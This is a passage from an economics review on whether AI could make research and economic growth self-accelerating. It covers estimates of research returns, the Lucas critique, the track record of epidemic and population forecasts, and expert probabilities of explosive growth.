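For r, they use estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year, while staff and computing for experiments both roughly triple. The ratio of the two growth rates gives r = 1. For capabilities, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. Doubling software efficiency should raise the score by about 4.5 points, if better software helps as much as an equal increase in computing power. With r = 1, acceleration requires a 4.5-point gain to double research effort, or about 15% more research productivity per point on a logarithmic scale. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7.

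To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI for software engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the leading Claude model did then. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold.

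If r = 1, a gain of 9% per point makes r·u·v about 0.56. At that value, the feedback cannot sustain an acceleration, but it can multiply the long-run growth from more people and computers by 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3.

The 9% figure is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the reported fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and a METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over 16 points, those gains would be 2% to 4% per point. Labour is also just one input to research. If it accounts for a third of research spending, making labour 9% more productive adds only about 3% to research effort.

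Yet the average may understate the latest gains. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the recent gain would be 17% per point, above the threshold.

The threshold is also uncertain, because estimates of how fast AI software improves vary widely. The table shows how the threshold changes if research effort triples each year.

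| Yearly improvement in software efficiency | r | Research gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (pretraining, small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5 times (pretraining, largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times (their main estimate) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (all stages of development) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times (all stages of development) | 2.1 | 7% |

At the highest estimate, a gain of 9% per point would already exceed the threshold. The threshold would also be lower if research effort grew more slowly. It would be about 10% if effort only doubled each year while efficiency tripled. The conclusion that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining therefore depends on which estimates are used. In a note for METR, two of the nine authors call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft".

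A second way to estimate u suggests a lower value. If laboratories spend efficiently, u equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI models, multiplied by the degree to which greater capability can replace a larger number of AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues put that second factor at 0.15 to 0.3. Even at 0.3, running AI models would have to take up more than half of all research spending for u to reach 15% per point. No public data exist on that share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but did not report its size.

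### Acceleration that fades or stays narrow

An economy or laboratory that passes the threshold can fall below it again. Suppose training a model takes two necessary steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step needed no computing power at all, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts that end this way because AI will probably be much better at some kinds of optimisation than others.

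Some software improvements may also work only on larger models. Efficiency in pretraining, the first stage of model training, appears to have improved faster for the largest models than for small ones. If computing power stopped growing, new methods might therefore help less than past trends suggest. Past trends may also reflect laboratories' search for methods that would use the additional computing power they expected.

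AI could also become much better at improving its own algorithms without becoming equally useful in the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term because computers can check results more easily in software and mathematics than in most other work. An r above 1 for AI software is therefore not enough to forecast explosive growth in gross world product.

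### The data that laboratories could release

AI companies could measure the largest unknowns. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their software efficiency is improving, including the computing power used to train models since 2024. They also ask for a breakdown of research spending into staff, data, experiments and the cost of running AI models. Finally, they ask for direct measures of AI's effect on research, which is the most uncertain part of the calculation. One such measure is the share of technical advances that AI produces.

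Laboratories could estimate σ by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying AI labour instead of human labour. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Their answers would be weaker evidence than an experiment but would help show whether computing power is a bottleneck.

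### How wide the range is

Estimates of r run from about 0.14 for corn to about 7 for chips, a 50-fold range across the fields in this literature. Estimates from US TFP fall between 0.25 and 0.32, well below the threshold of 1. For AI software, the plausible range is about 0.4 to 2.1 across the measures of progress that Cunningham and colleagues collect. The ranges for Stockfish, computer vision and reinforcement learning also include 1. The available data therefore cannot show whether progress would speed up or slow down if AI did all software research on a fixed stock of computers.

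## Whether relationships measured in the past will hold under AI

More data would make estimates of r more precise, but those estimates would still describe research done by people. A forecaster who applies them to AI researchers assumes that r stays the same when AI replaces people. Economists have argued about this kind of assumption for half a century, mostly in connection with inflation.

### Lucas and the Phillips curve

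In the decades after the Second World War, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a relation called the Phillips curve. The large statistical models of the time implied that a government could keep unemployment down permanently by accepting higher inflation. In 1976, Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that the relation would change once a government tried to use it.

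In Lucas's model, a seller sees the price of its own product straight away but not the general price level. If the price goes up, customers may want more of that product, which makes extra production worthwhile, or all prices may be rising, which doesn't. The seller cannot distinguish these cases and raises production a little. Unexpected inflation therefore raises output:

output above normal = k × (inflation − expected inflation)

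Suppose k is 0.5 and inflation has varied around 2% for years, so people expect 2%. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above normal. An economist who fitted a line to these years would predict that permanent inflation of 6% would keep output 2% above normal. Output would rise at first, but once people expected 6%, it would return to normal.

The slope k can also change, because it is proportional to the share of price variation that is specific to individual products. If specific and general price changes have the same variance, that share is one half. If erratic policy tripled the variance of general price changes, the share would fall to a quarter and k would halve.

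Lucas accepted that the models of his day forecast well over short periods. He compared them to a model whose parameters drift in random steps, which can be accurate for a few quarters even though its long-run uncertainty grows without limit. If trend growth drifted randomly by about 0.1 percentage points a year, the typical error from this drift would be 0.3 points after 10 years and 0.9 after 75.

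Changes in expectations can have large effects. Earlier researchers had estimated how an investment tax credit affects firms' demand for equipment by assuming that firms expected it to be permanent. Lucas calculated that a credit that typically lasted one year, with five-year gaps, would raise demand about 4.5 times as much as a permanent one, because firms would hurry to use it.

### What makes a parameter structural

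Christopher Sims defines a structure as something that stays fixed when policy changes, so what counts as a structure depends on the policy change. *Macroeconomics and Reality* (Sims 1980) gives the example of a sales tax. If a government has often varied the tax for reasons unrelated to the market, past taxes and sales are enough to predict the effect of another change. If there has never been a tax, economists have to estimate the supply and demand curves separately.

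Firms have been replacing workers with machines for two centuries, so past data provide some evidence of how further automation of this kind would affect growth. AI that did all research would have little precedent in those data. Jones and Tonetti's two projections partly reflect this difference, since one treats AI as a continuation of past automation and the other treats it as a break.

Lucas wrote about government policy and the expectations of people affected by it, so applying his argument to a new technology extends it. In a footnote, he treated technological change as a separate cause of drift in production functions, and thought random steps would probably describe it well. AI could instead change production by a large amount in one direction. It could also work through expectations, for instance if firms delayed buying machines because they expected better ones soon. But forecasters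 have to ask which parameters stay fixed under both policy and technological change, just as they do in epidemics, when people change their behaviour as cases rise.

### What a fitted growth curve averages

The exponent B in a hyperbolic curve is not structural in this sense. In Kremer's model, it describes growth only while extra output leads to extra people. The demographic transition ended that relationship, so a curve fitted to the whole record gives a single B for two different regimes. The value of B depends partly on how many observations come from each. This may be one reason Roodman's estimate fell from 0.55 to 0.43 when he used yearly data after 1950.

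If machines did research and firms built more of them as output rose, growth would have a new feedback loop, and the B fitted to past data would describe that loop only by coincidence. The 2% trend in US income per person has the same weakness, because it is also a fitted curve, with B set to zero, from a period in which people did the research.

### How AI could change σ, λ and β

A growth model can represent the new feedback explicitly. Coey suggests adding a stock of digital workers that grows with investment in AI, so that slow growth in the human workforce holds back output less. But the values of σ, λ and β would still come from data on an economy of human workers and researchers.

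Much of the evidence on σ comes from economy-wide estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, such as the estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 that Jones and Tonetti cite. These estimates also reflect firms switching tasks from people to machines. When wages rise relative to the cost of machines, the number of tasks that firms switch depends on how many tasks machines can almost do. AI that could almost do many tasks would therefore raise the economy-wide elasticity even if σ stayed the same.

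σ itself could also rise, if inventors used AI to find ways to do without the scarcest tasks. It could fall if the tasks left to people were the ones that the economy finds hardest to do without.

The list of tasks may change as well. Jones and Tonetti keep the list fixed and treat inventions as new ways of doing old tasks, as when farmers switched from tilling by hand to using an ox and later a tractor. They point out that in an economy with weak links, adding a new essential task could easily reduce output. If AI systems needed people to check their work, for example, checking could become another bottleneck.

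Coey argues that AI could raise λ by helping scientists direct their efforts and search more efficiently. AI researchers might also share results immediately, which would reduce duplicated work. But a thousand copies of one model might all pursue the same idea, which would lower λ.

The exponent β could fall because, as Coey also argues, AI makes it easier to find and combine earlier work. This would matter most if ideas have become harder to find mainly because people need longer to learn what is already known. β could rise if AI quickly used up the ideas that need only thought and computation, and left those that need slow physical experiments. The economy's average β could change even if no field's β did. It would fall if research shifted towards fields like chips, where β is far lower than in the economy as a whole.

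Coey supports these suggestions with anecdotes rather than measurements, and early growth data might not show whether they are right. Better search could raise researcher productivity δ instead of λ, and the long-run effects would be very different. In the next table, technology initially grows by 1% a year, with λ = 1, β = 3 and research effort growing by 3% a year. The technology level is set to 1 at the time of the change, so a lower β has no immediate effect on growth.

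| Change | Growth at once | After 20 years | After 50 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ doubles | 2% | 1.38% | 1.13% | 1% |
| β falls from 3 to 2 | 1% | 1.18% | 1.35% | 1.5% |

Doubling δ produces faster growth for about 30 years, but its effect on growth fades, leaving technology 26% higher than it would have been. The lower β raises growth permanently, but the effect is barely visible at first. A rise in λ would also take time to show, because it matters only as research effort grows. An early jump in growth would therefore be poor evidence that r had changed.

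Other parameters can drift even without AI. In *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique*, Hurtado studied models that central banks use, which derive the economy's behaviour from the decisions of households and firms. He found that most parameters drifted, including supposedly structural ones such as capital's share in production. AI that replaced labour would probably raise this share.

### Sims on restrictions that nobody believes

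The models that Lucas criticised were already presented as structural. Their builders had separated supply from demand by assuming, for example, that a variable affects only one of them. Sims called the resulting claims "incredible". Even Brazilian weather, which seems to affect only the supply of coffee, can also affect American demand for it, because Americans who read about a frost in Brazil may stock up before the price rises.

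Sims (1982) adds that such restrictions are mainly simplifications that do not conflict with the data, rather than prior knowledge about the economy. Many assumptions in growth models are also simplifications of this kind. Davidson and colleagues set σ to exactly 1, Jones and Tonetti keep the list of tasks fixed, and both set λ to 1. These choices make the models easier to solve, but nobody has independent evidence that they are exactly right.

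Sims also showed that data can be uninformative no matter how long the record is. In one of his examples, a firm must buy its inputs one period ahead and always expects the same demand. It buys the same quantities every time, so its records cannot show how much it would cost to change those quantities. Similarly, a century of data on human research cannot show how the output of machine researchers would rise with their number.

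Sims still thought the models could be useful. False restrictions can improve a large model's forecasts by reducing the number of parameters to estimate from limited data. He agreed with Lucas that choosing between policy regimes requires a model of expectations, but he thought most policy work carried out an existing regime, for which a reduced-form model is often good enough. He proposed estimating such models with few restrictions and treating every variable as something to be explained.

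### How often the critique has mattered

According to *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*, by Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, Keynesian economists in the 1970s and 1980s rejected Lucas's argument as a general principle and investigated whether it mattered in practice. *The Lucas Critique in Practice* (Ericsson and Irons, 1995) examined every article in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no evidence that the problem he described had occurred.

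Models that include people's expectations can also have unstable parameters. In *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) tested equations for US inflation and output across changes in monetary policy, including the Federal Reserve's change of procedures in October 1979. Some equations based on expectations were less stable than simpler ones that used only past values, and they fitted the data much worse.

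*Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (Rudebusch, 2002) explains why the simpler equations had held up. Rudebusch simulated an economy in which people look ahead, changed the central bank's behaviour by about as much as it had changed in reality, and fitted a backward-looking model to the results. The model's parameters looked stable because the policy changes were modest and affected them only weakly.

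The tests may also have missed real changes. Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, point out that standard tests assume that random errors are the same size before and after a policy change. In the US, the errors became smaller after the early 1980s, which made the tests less likely to detect a change in the parameters. After correcting for this, they found that the critique mattered in both US data and simulations.

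These studies are good evidence that a relation can survive a moderate change in policy. In one of Rudebusch's examples, the central bank raises interest rates by 2.5 points instead of 1.1 for each extra point of inflation. Replacing all human researchers would be a far larger change and would directly affect how the economy produces ideas. Estrella and Fuhrer warn that a relation that was stable through past changes will not necessarily be stable through future ones.

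### What 150 years of steady growth tests

The stability of US growth at about 2% is more relevant than the monetary studies because it lasted through electrification and computing. If either technology had permanently lowered β from 3 to 2, long-run growth would have risen by half, and the rise should be visible in a century of data. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines took over most of the remaining human tasks in private business after 1950, yet there was no lasting acceleration in growth. This is strong evidence that automating a large share of tasks need not speed up growth.

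The historical record is weaker evidence that each parameter stayed the same. Jones describes one-off gains from more schooling and a larger share of people in research, and these may have hidden a change in λ or β. People also remained essential to research throughout, so the record does not show what happens when they are not.

A model can match this stability and still predict faster growth. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, which they base on the same history, growth accelerates for at least 50 years. In his 2026 essay, Jones also considers acceleration "distinctly possible" despite the steady record.

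### What the critique establishes about each method

A fitted curve has no term for AI, but it can project where the economy would go if the old feedbacks continued. That projection may be the best available forecast for a few years ahead. The critique does not show whether the curve is too high or too low.

A growth model avoids the problem only for the relations it changes explicitly. If a forecaster replaces people with machines in the model but keeps r at 0.32, that value is as much an extrapolation as B. Its standard error reflects uncertainty about past research but not any effect of AI, so the forecast needs a wider range.

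Changes in λ and β matter most when the estimate of r is close to a threshold. Suppose AI could leave λ anywhere from 0.75 to 1 and β anywhere from 2 to 4. Then r for the whole economy would lie between 0.19 and 0.5. Automated research alone would still not produce an explosion, because that requires an r of 1. An explosion would still be possible if machines did all work and natural resources kept a 5% share of income, because that requires an r of only 0.05. For AI software, where estimates of r are close to 1, even a small change in λ or β could turn slowing progress into accelerating progress.

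Lucas's remedy was to estimate how parameters vary with policy. Economists could similarly compare r and σ across firms and fields that use AI to different degrees, but they would still have to extrapolate from partial to full automation.

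## How the two methods performed for epidemics and populations

Epidemiologists and demographers also choose between fitting curves and modelling mechanisms. Some extend the curve of past cases or population, while others model how a disease passes between people, or how births, deaths and migration change a population. Epidemiologists can check their forecasts within weeks, and demographers within decades.

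### Farr's law and the AIDS epidemic

In 1840 the British statistician William Farr proposed that epidemics rise and fall along a roughly symmetrical bell curve. On such a curve, the ratio of each year's cases to the previous year's shrinks by a constant factor K. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the cases in three successive years, then

x₃/x₂ = K · x₂/x₁

Dennis Bregman and Alexander Langmuir of the University of Southern California applied this law to AIDS in the United States, where reported new cases had risen from 920 in 1982 to 19,333 in 1987. They used a K of 0.8647, according to Nishiura's *Lessons from previous predictions of HIV/AIDS in the United States and Japan* (2007). The table shows their forecast, as reported in The Globe and Mail's *Experts challenge U.S. report on AIDS forecasting decline* (1990), and the result of the same calculation with a slightly higher K.

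| Year | Forecast new cases (K = 0.8647) | With K = 0.93 |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 21,978 | 23,600 |
| 1989 | 21,604 | 26,900 |
| 1990 | 18,363 | 28,400 |
| 1995 | 921 | 12,700 |

Raising K by less than 8% makes the 1995 figure almost 14 times as high, because each year's ratio is calculated from the previous year's. Six yearly counts could not determine K precisely enough for a forecast eight years ahead.

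Cases peaked later and much higher than Bregman and Langmuir forecast, and the US still had tens of thousands of new cases in 1995. The journal had published the paper alongside two editorials opposing it, and a survey from the late 1980s had already estimated that the number of people with HIV was five times the total number of AIDS cases the curve implied. Nishiura points out that Bregman and Langmuir gave no reason why AIDS should follow a symmetrical curve. HIV takes years to cause AIDS, and the delay varies widely between people.

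A method called back-calculation uses that delay. It starts from the equation

AIDS cases in year t = sum over earlier years s of (infections in year s) × (share who develop AIDS after t − s years)

and works backwards from known cases to past infections, then forwards to future cases. In a distribution of delays that Japanese researchers used, only 19% of infected people develop AIDS within five years, and half within eight and a half. Most people infected in 1985 would therefore become AIDS cases after 1990, unless treatment delayed the disease. Back-calculation counts these people, while Farr's law has no term for them. But only 2.5% develop AIDS within two years, so case reports contain almost no information about the newest infections.

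The Japanese forecasts show that including the delay is not enough to make a forecast accurate. About 20% of AIDS patients in Japan had received an HIV diagnosis before they became ill, so the researchers assumed that doctors had diagnosed the same share of all infections. They also assumed that new infections would rise in a straight line. Both assumptions were poor, and the forecasts were too high for all three groups they covered.

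Poor data limited every method. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, estimated that the data behind the national forecasts captured only about two thirds of AIDS cases and other fatal HIV-related illnesses. Forecasters should therefore have raised the counts by about 50%, but the government's forecast raised them by 19%.

### The IHME curve for COVID-19

In March 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington began to publish forecasts of COVID-19 deaths and hospital demand for each US state. Its first model fitted an S-shaped curve to cumulative deaths:

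D(t) = (M/2)·[1 + erf(k(t − m))]

M is the final number of deaths, m is the day daily deaths peak, and k sets how steep the curve is. The error function, erf, rises from −1 to 1. Under this formula, daily deaths follow a symmetrical bell curve, falling as fast as they rose, as in Farr's law.

If daily deaths follow a bell curve, their growth rate falls by the same amount every day. Suppose daily deaths are growing at 20% a day. If that rate falls by one percentage point a day, the peak comes after 20 days, at about 7 times the current number. If it falls by half a point a day, the peak comes after 40 days, at about 55 times the current number. These two cases are hard to tell apart from a few weeks of noisy death counts.

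*Learning as We Go* (2020) compared the first forecasts with the deaths that followed. On the days examined, deaths in between 51% and 76% of states fell outside the 95% prediction interval, which should miss about 5% of outcomes. Later updates did not make the central forecasts more accurate.

In early May, IHME replaced the pure curve fit with a hybrid that included a model of transmission. The bell curve could not represent a slow decline or a second wave, and it had no term for the effect of states lifting their restrictions.

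Modelling transmission did not guarantee reliable intervals either. *A Case Study in Model Failure?* (2020) compared four models' forecasts of daily deaths in New York State. The intervals from IHME and from YYG, an independent model that simulated transmission, missed the 95% coverage target at every horizon. A University of Texas model, which extended the curve-fitting approach, tended to predict too few deaths, and its intervals were less reliable at longer horizons. With few exceptions, no more than 30% of any model's daily forecasts came within 10% of the recorded number.

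Forecasters who extended recent trends by only a week did better. *Curating a COVID-19 data repository and forecasting county-level death counts* (2020) combined simple statistical predictors for US counties and based its intervals on the predictors' recent errors. From 11 April to 10 May, the seven-day intervals contained the actual cumulative deaths 95.6% of the time on average. Many counties had few or no deaths, which made them easier to forecast, but coverage was still 87.9% in counties with at least ten deaths.

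### What a compartment model adds

The simplest transmission model divides a population of N people into three groups: S who can still catch the disease, I who are infectious, and R who have recovered or died.

dS/dt = −b·S·I/N

dI/dt = b·S·I/N − c·I

dR/dt = c·I

Each infectious person passes on the disease at rate b while everyone is susceptible, and stops being infectious at rate c. The average infectious period is 1/c, so the first cases each infect b/c people on average. The epidemic peaks when the susceptible share, S/N, has fallen to c/b. In the model, a lockdown lowers b, and a second wave can follow if b rises again while many people are still susceptible.

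At the start S is almost equal to N, so the second equation becomes dI/dt = (b − c)·I. Infections grow exponentially at the rate b − c, and we can estimate only that difference from early case counts, not b or c separately. All three epidemics in the table start by growing 10% a day.

| Infectious period | People infected by each early case (b/c) | Infectious at the peak | Ever infected |
|---|---|---|---|
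| 2 days | 1.2 | 1.5% | 31% |
| 5 days | 1.5 | 6% | 58% |
| 10 days | 2.0 | 15% | 80% |

Forecasters also can't tell from death counts alone how many people have been infected. Suppose b/c is 2 and a city of a million people has recorded 1,000 deaths. If the disease kills 1% of those infected, 100,000 people have caught it and most of the epidemic is still to come. If it kills 0.2%, 500,000 have caught it and the epidemic is at its peak. Growth models have the same problem, called observational equivalence, but epidemiologists can solve much of it within weeks by tracing contacts to measure the infectious period and testing blood samples to find out how many people have had the disease. They still have to forecast b, which changes when frightened people stay at home.

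### The Forecast Hub

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a project of the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, collected forecasts every week from April 2020 and combined them into a published ensemble forecast. By May 2022 it held over 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 27 of the models on weekly deaths up to October 2021. The score penalised intervals for being too wide as well as for missing the outcome. About two thirds of the models beat a naive baseline forecast that deaths would stay at their latest level. The ensemble was the most consistently accurate. Errors 20 weeks ahead were three to five times as large as errors one week ahead.

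Individual models did less well in a different test. Colonna, Nane and colleagues (2022), in *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*, applied a method designed for checking expert judgement to 22 models' forecasts for 2021. Most of the models did worse than a naive baseline, and many gave narrow intervals that missed the actual outcome. Ensembles again did well.

The Hub accepted any method, and some teams, including IHME, combined curve fitting with models of mechanism, so these results don't cleanly compare the two. They do show that models of transmission did not always beat a forecast of no change, even a few weeks ahead.

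### Pearl and Reed's logistic curve

Population forecasts cover much longer periods. Pearl and Reed (1920), in *On the Rate of Growth of the Population of the United States*, fitted a logistic curve to the US censuses from 1790 to 1910. In this curve the growth rate falls in a straight line as population y approaches a ceiling L:

growth rate of y = a·(1 − y/L)

They soon revised the parameters slightly, to a = 3.13% a year and L = 197 million. At the 1910 population of 92 million, the formula then gives growth of about 1.7% a year.

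The logistic equation has a simple mechanism behind it. In extracts reprinted in *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation* (Shulman, 1997), Pearl and Reed assume that growth depends on the existing population and on the land's unused capacity to support more people. They estimate the capacity, L, by fitting the curve rather than measuring it separately. They also warn that fitting a curve cannot prove the law behind it.

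The table compares the forecasts in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940* (Pearl, Reed and Kish, 1940) with later census counts. The counts from 1950 on come from *Forecasting the U.S. Population with the Gompertz Growth Curve* (Pflaumer).

| Year | Forecast (millions) | Census (millions) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 107.4 | 105.7 | +1.6% |
| 1930 | 122.4 | 122.7 | −0.3% |
| 1940 | 136.3 | 131.4 | +3.7% |
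| 1950 | 148.7 | 151.3 | −1.8% |
| 1960 | 159.2 | 179.3 | −11% |
| 1980 | 174.9 | 226.6 | −23% |
| 2000 | 184.7 | 281.4 | −34% |

The forecast was excellent for 40 years after the last census used to fit the curve. The baby boom then pushed the population above the curve, and in the 1960s the population passed the curve's supposed ceiling. Anyone who judged the method by its record up to 1950 would have trusted it far too much.

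Updating the logistic curve after the low count of 1940 made the long-range forecast worse. Pearl and colleagues' new fit had a ceiling of 184 million and lowered the forecast for 2000 to 174 million. Pflaumer fitted the same equation to data up to 2010 and got a ceiling of 485 million. The curve fits each period well, but the estimated ceiling depends on when the data end.

### Forecasting births, deaths and migration

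Most official agencies use the cohort-component method to project population. The demographer starts with the number of people of each age and sex. For each year of the projection, they apply a survival rate to each age group, add net migrants, and multiply the number of women of each age by a birth rate to get the newborns. This gives the whole age structure for every future year, which a curve fitted to total population cannot provide. In a 20-year projection, everyone over 20 in the final year was counted at the start, apart from later migrants.

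The total still depends on future births. If there are 16 births a year per thousand people and the demographer's forecast of that rate is 25% too high, projected growth is too high by 0.4 percentage points a year. After 20 years, the projected population is about 8% too large.

Fertility errors were often this large or larger. Mulder (2002), in *Accuracy of the U.S. Census Bureau National Population Projections*, checked the Bureau's forecasts from 1947 to 1994. US births per thousand women of childbearing age rose to 122.7 in 1957 and fell to 65.2 by 1976, and forecasters missed both turns. The forecast made from 1970 data overestimated births by 29% on average in its first five years, partly because its starting figure was too high.

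Mulder also compared the Bureau's forecasts with those from a rule that held the latest population growth rate constant. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) in the yearly growth rate, in percentage points.

| Method | 5 years ahead | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Constant growth | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.46 |

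The simple rule was more accurate than the Bureau in 32 of 51 comparisons across individual forecasts and horizons. Fertility was stable from 1982 on, and four of the Bureau's five forecasts from that period were more accurate than the rule over five years. Mulder attributes the Bureau's improvement mainly to that stability.

The least accurate projections were made just before the baby boom. *Evaluating the Accuracy of U.S. Population Projection Models* lists one from 1945 that underestimated growth by an average of 0.92 percentage points a year over the next 40 years, which made its population figure for 1985 about 31% too low. Pearl and Reed's curve was about 25% too low for 1985, although they had fitted it to data that ended in 1910.

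Some even simpler curves did well. In 1900 the physicist James Stevens fitted a parabola to the US censuses up to 1880 and predicted 287.8 million people for 2000, 2% too many. In Pflaumer's tests on forecasts made from 1950 to 2000, a parabola's typical error 20 years ahead was 0.15 points, against 0.60 for the logistic. But nobody in 1900 could have known which curve to choose. Another simple curve, the constant growth rate Edward Wigglesworth proposed in 1775, implies 640 million Americans in 1975, about three times the actual number.

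Models of mechanism have a better record in international population forecasts. The demographer Nathan Keyfitz examined 1,100 projections for many countries, mostly by the United Nations, and found them far more accurate than assuming constant growth rates. This may be because demographers could expect fertility and mortality to fall as countries developed, while a constant growth rate ignores such changes.

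Bulatao's *Visible and Invisible Sources of Error in World Population Projections* reports that 11 world forecasts made since 1957 missed the population of 2000 by 2.6% on average, against about 15% for von Foerster's hyperbola. But over 5 to 15 years, errors for individual countries were seven or eight times as large as errors for the world, and many of them cancelled out in the world total. Forecasters also often expected both too many births and too many deaths, which have opposite effects on the total. An accurate total is therefore weak evidence that each part of the model was right.

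### When mechanism helped

Models of mechanism helped most when the future depended on things that had already happened. For example, people infected with HIV in 1985 would develop AIDS years later, and most of the adults of 2000 were already alive in 1980. These models also helped when they included a change that was absent from the past data, such as a lockdown or a fall in fertility.

Modelling the mechanism helped much less when the forecaster had to guess an important input. Demographers of the 1940s had the correct equations for population change, but assumed that low fertility would continue. They were still extrapolating, but from birth rates instead of total population. Growth models likewise require forecasters to extrapolate the pace of automation, the elasticity of substitution and the returns to research. Demographers can at least start from the number of people already born.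 Growth forecasters have little comparable data, because most of the machines that would drive growth in 2050 do not yet exist.

The accuracy of population projections depended as much on starting data as on theory. Bulatao finds that errors in the starting population and rates of birth, death and migration account for more than half the error in projections of up to 25 years. For AI, the corresponding starting figures include how much research AI already does, and public estimates of that are rough.

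Forecasters of epidemics and populations can test a method on many states, countries and periods, and widen their intervals when outcomes keep falling outside them. Forecasts of AI-driven growth can't yet be tested this way, because AI has not replaced most labour or research in any economy. Nobody can therefore calculate how often a 95% interval for AI-driven growth contains the outcome, and a single forecast for 2050 can't be scored until then.

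## What reviews since 2021 agree and disagree on

Several economists and AI researchers have reviewed the arguments about AI-driven growth since 2021. Their judgement matters more than it would in epidemiology, because nobody can yet score forecasts of AI-driven growth against outcomes. They mostly agree on what the models imply but disagree on how closely the real economy would follow them.

### A 30% chance by 2100

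Davidson asked whether economics gives a strong reason to dismiss forecasts of very powerful AI. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had estimated a roughly 80% chance of AI raising world growth to 20–30% a year by 2100. If economic evidence showed that growth would stay near 3%, her estimate would be wrong. He compared long-run data, growth models and expert forecasts, and concluded that the evidence did not rule out such growth.

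He gives three arguments that advanced AI could cause explosive growth. First, models in which people produce ideas explain the long acceleration of past growth, and AI workers could restore the feedback loop that ended with the demographic transition. Second, models designed for the steady growth of the twentieth century also predict explosive growth once capital can easily replace labour. Third, even if neither kind of model is reliable, growth has risen greatly before, so 120 years of steady growth are not enough to rule out another rise.

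Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 30%, defining it as more than ten years of annual growth above 30% in gross world product per person. He gives a 45% chance that by 2080 AI will be able to do any job that a top-quality remote worker can do. If it can, he thinks there is an 80% chance that AI would tend to cause explosive growth, and a 75% chance that no unforeseen bottleneck would stop it. These numbers multiply to 27%, and he adds about one percentage point for explosive growth without such AI. He writes that on a different day his answer might be 15% or 60%. He considers a slowdown more likely than explosive growth, with a 40% chance that growth per person stays below 1.5% a year.

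A 2018 survey of economists produced a far lower probability of 30% growth. Their combined forecast for growth in GWP per person to 2100 was 2.06% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.12 percentage points, which puts 30% about 25 standard deviations above the forecast. But the organisers showed them only twentieth-century data and did not mention advanced AI, and the economists rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10.

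### Nine counterarguments

Erdil and Besiroglu assume AI can do most or all jobs and ask whether growth would rise about tenfold. They identify three possible drivers: increasing returns once machines do research, rapid growth in the number of AI workers, and a large one-off gain from automating most tasks quickly. The one-off gain does not require full automation. If people kept 10% of tasks and σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, were 0.5, output could rise 100-fold. Growth would average more than 30% a year if that took 17 years or less. Of the three arguments, they trust this one least, partly because it assumes almost unlimited AI labour for every automated task.

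They then estimate how likely each of nine counterarguments is to prevent explosive growth.

| Counterargument | Chance that it prevents explosive growth | Main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 10–33% | The gains would tempt countries to allow AI |
| Scarce land, energy or capital | 10–33% | Use of land and energy could grow at least 100-fold |
| Slow automation | 10–33% | Hard tasks probably need only decades longer than easy ones |
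| AI that does not reliably do what people want | 10–33% | People would have to keep a large share of tasks |
| Statistics that miss the growth | 10–33% | Statistical agencies would adapt |
| Research harder than expected | 1–10% | More AI workers could be enough without better technology |
| Preference for human-made goods | 1–10% | Gains from all other goods would still be large |
| No acceleration from earlier technologies | 1–10% | None of them made labour accumulable |
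| Fundamental physical limits | 1–10% | The economy is far from reaching them |

If the nine were independent, these ranges would imply a 9% to 57% chance that none of them prevents explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the nine are correlated, which raises that chance. If large numbers of AI systems turn out to be very good at solving problems, they could get around most bottlenecks. Otherwise, several bottlenecks would probably hold growth back at once.

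Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not (33–66%) if AI can do most or all tasks, and they think any estimate below 20% is unreasonably low. They also reject high confidence in explosive growth, because the forecast applies growth models to conditions in which they haven't been tested. Nor is it known how strictly governments will regulate AI or how valuable superhuman abilities would be.

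Erdil and Besiroglu describe Davidson's 30% as conditional on advanced AI, but it accounts for the chance that such AI never arrives. His conditional figure is about 60%, so the two reviews nearly agree. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be, because both reviews use similar models and the same estimate of research returns from Bloom and colleagues. Erdil and Besiroglu also thank Davidson for comments and his employer for funding.

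### When machines do all the work

Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed the theory, agree that growth accelerates in standard models. The main dispute about full automation is whether those models describe a real economy.

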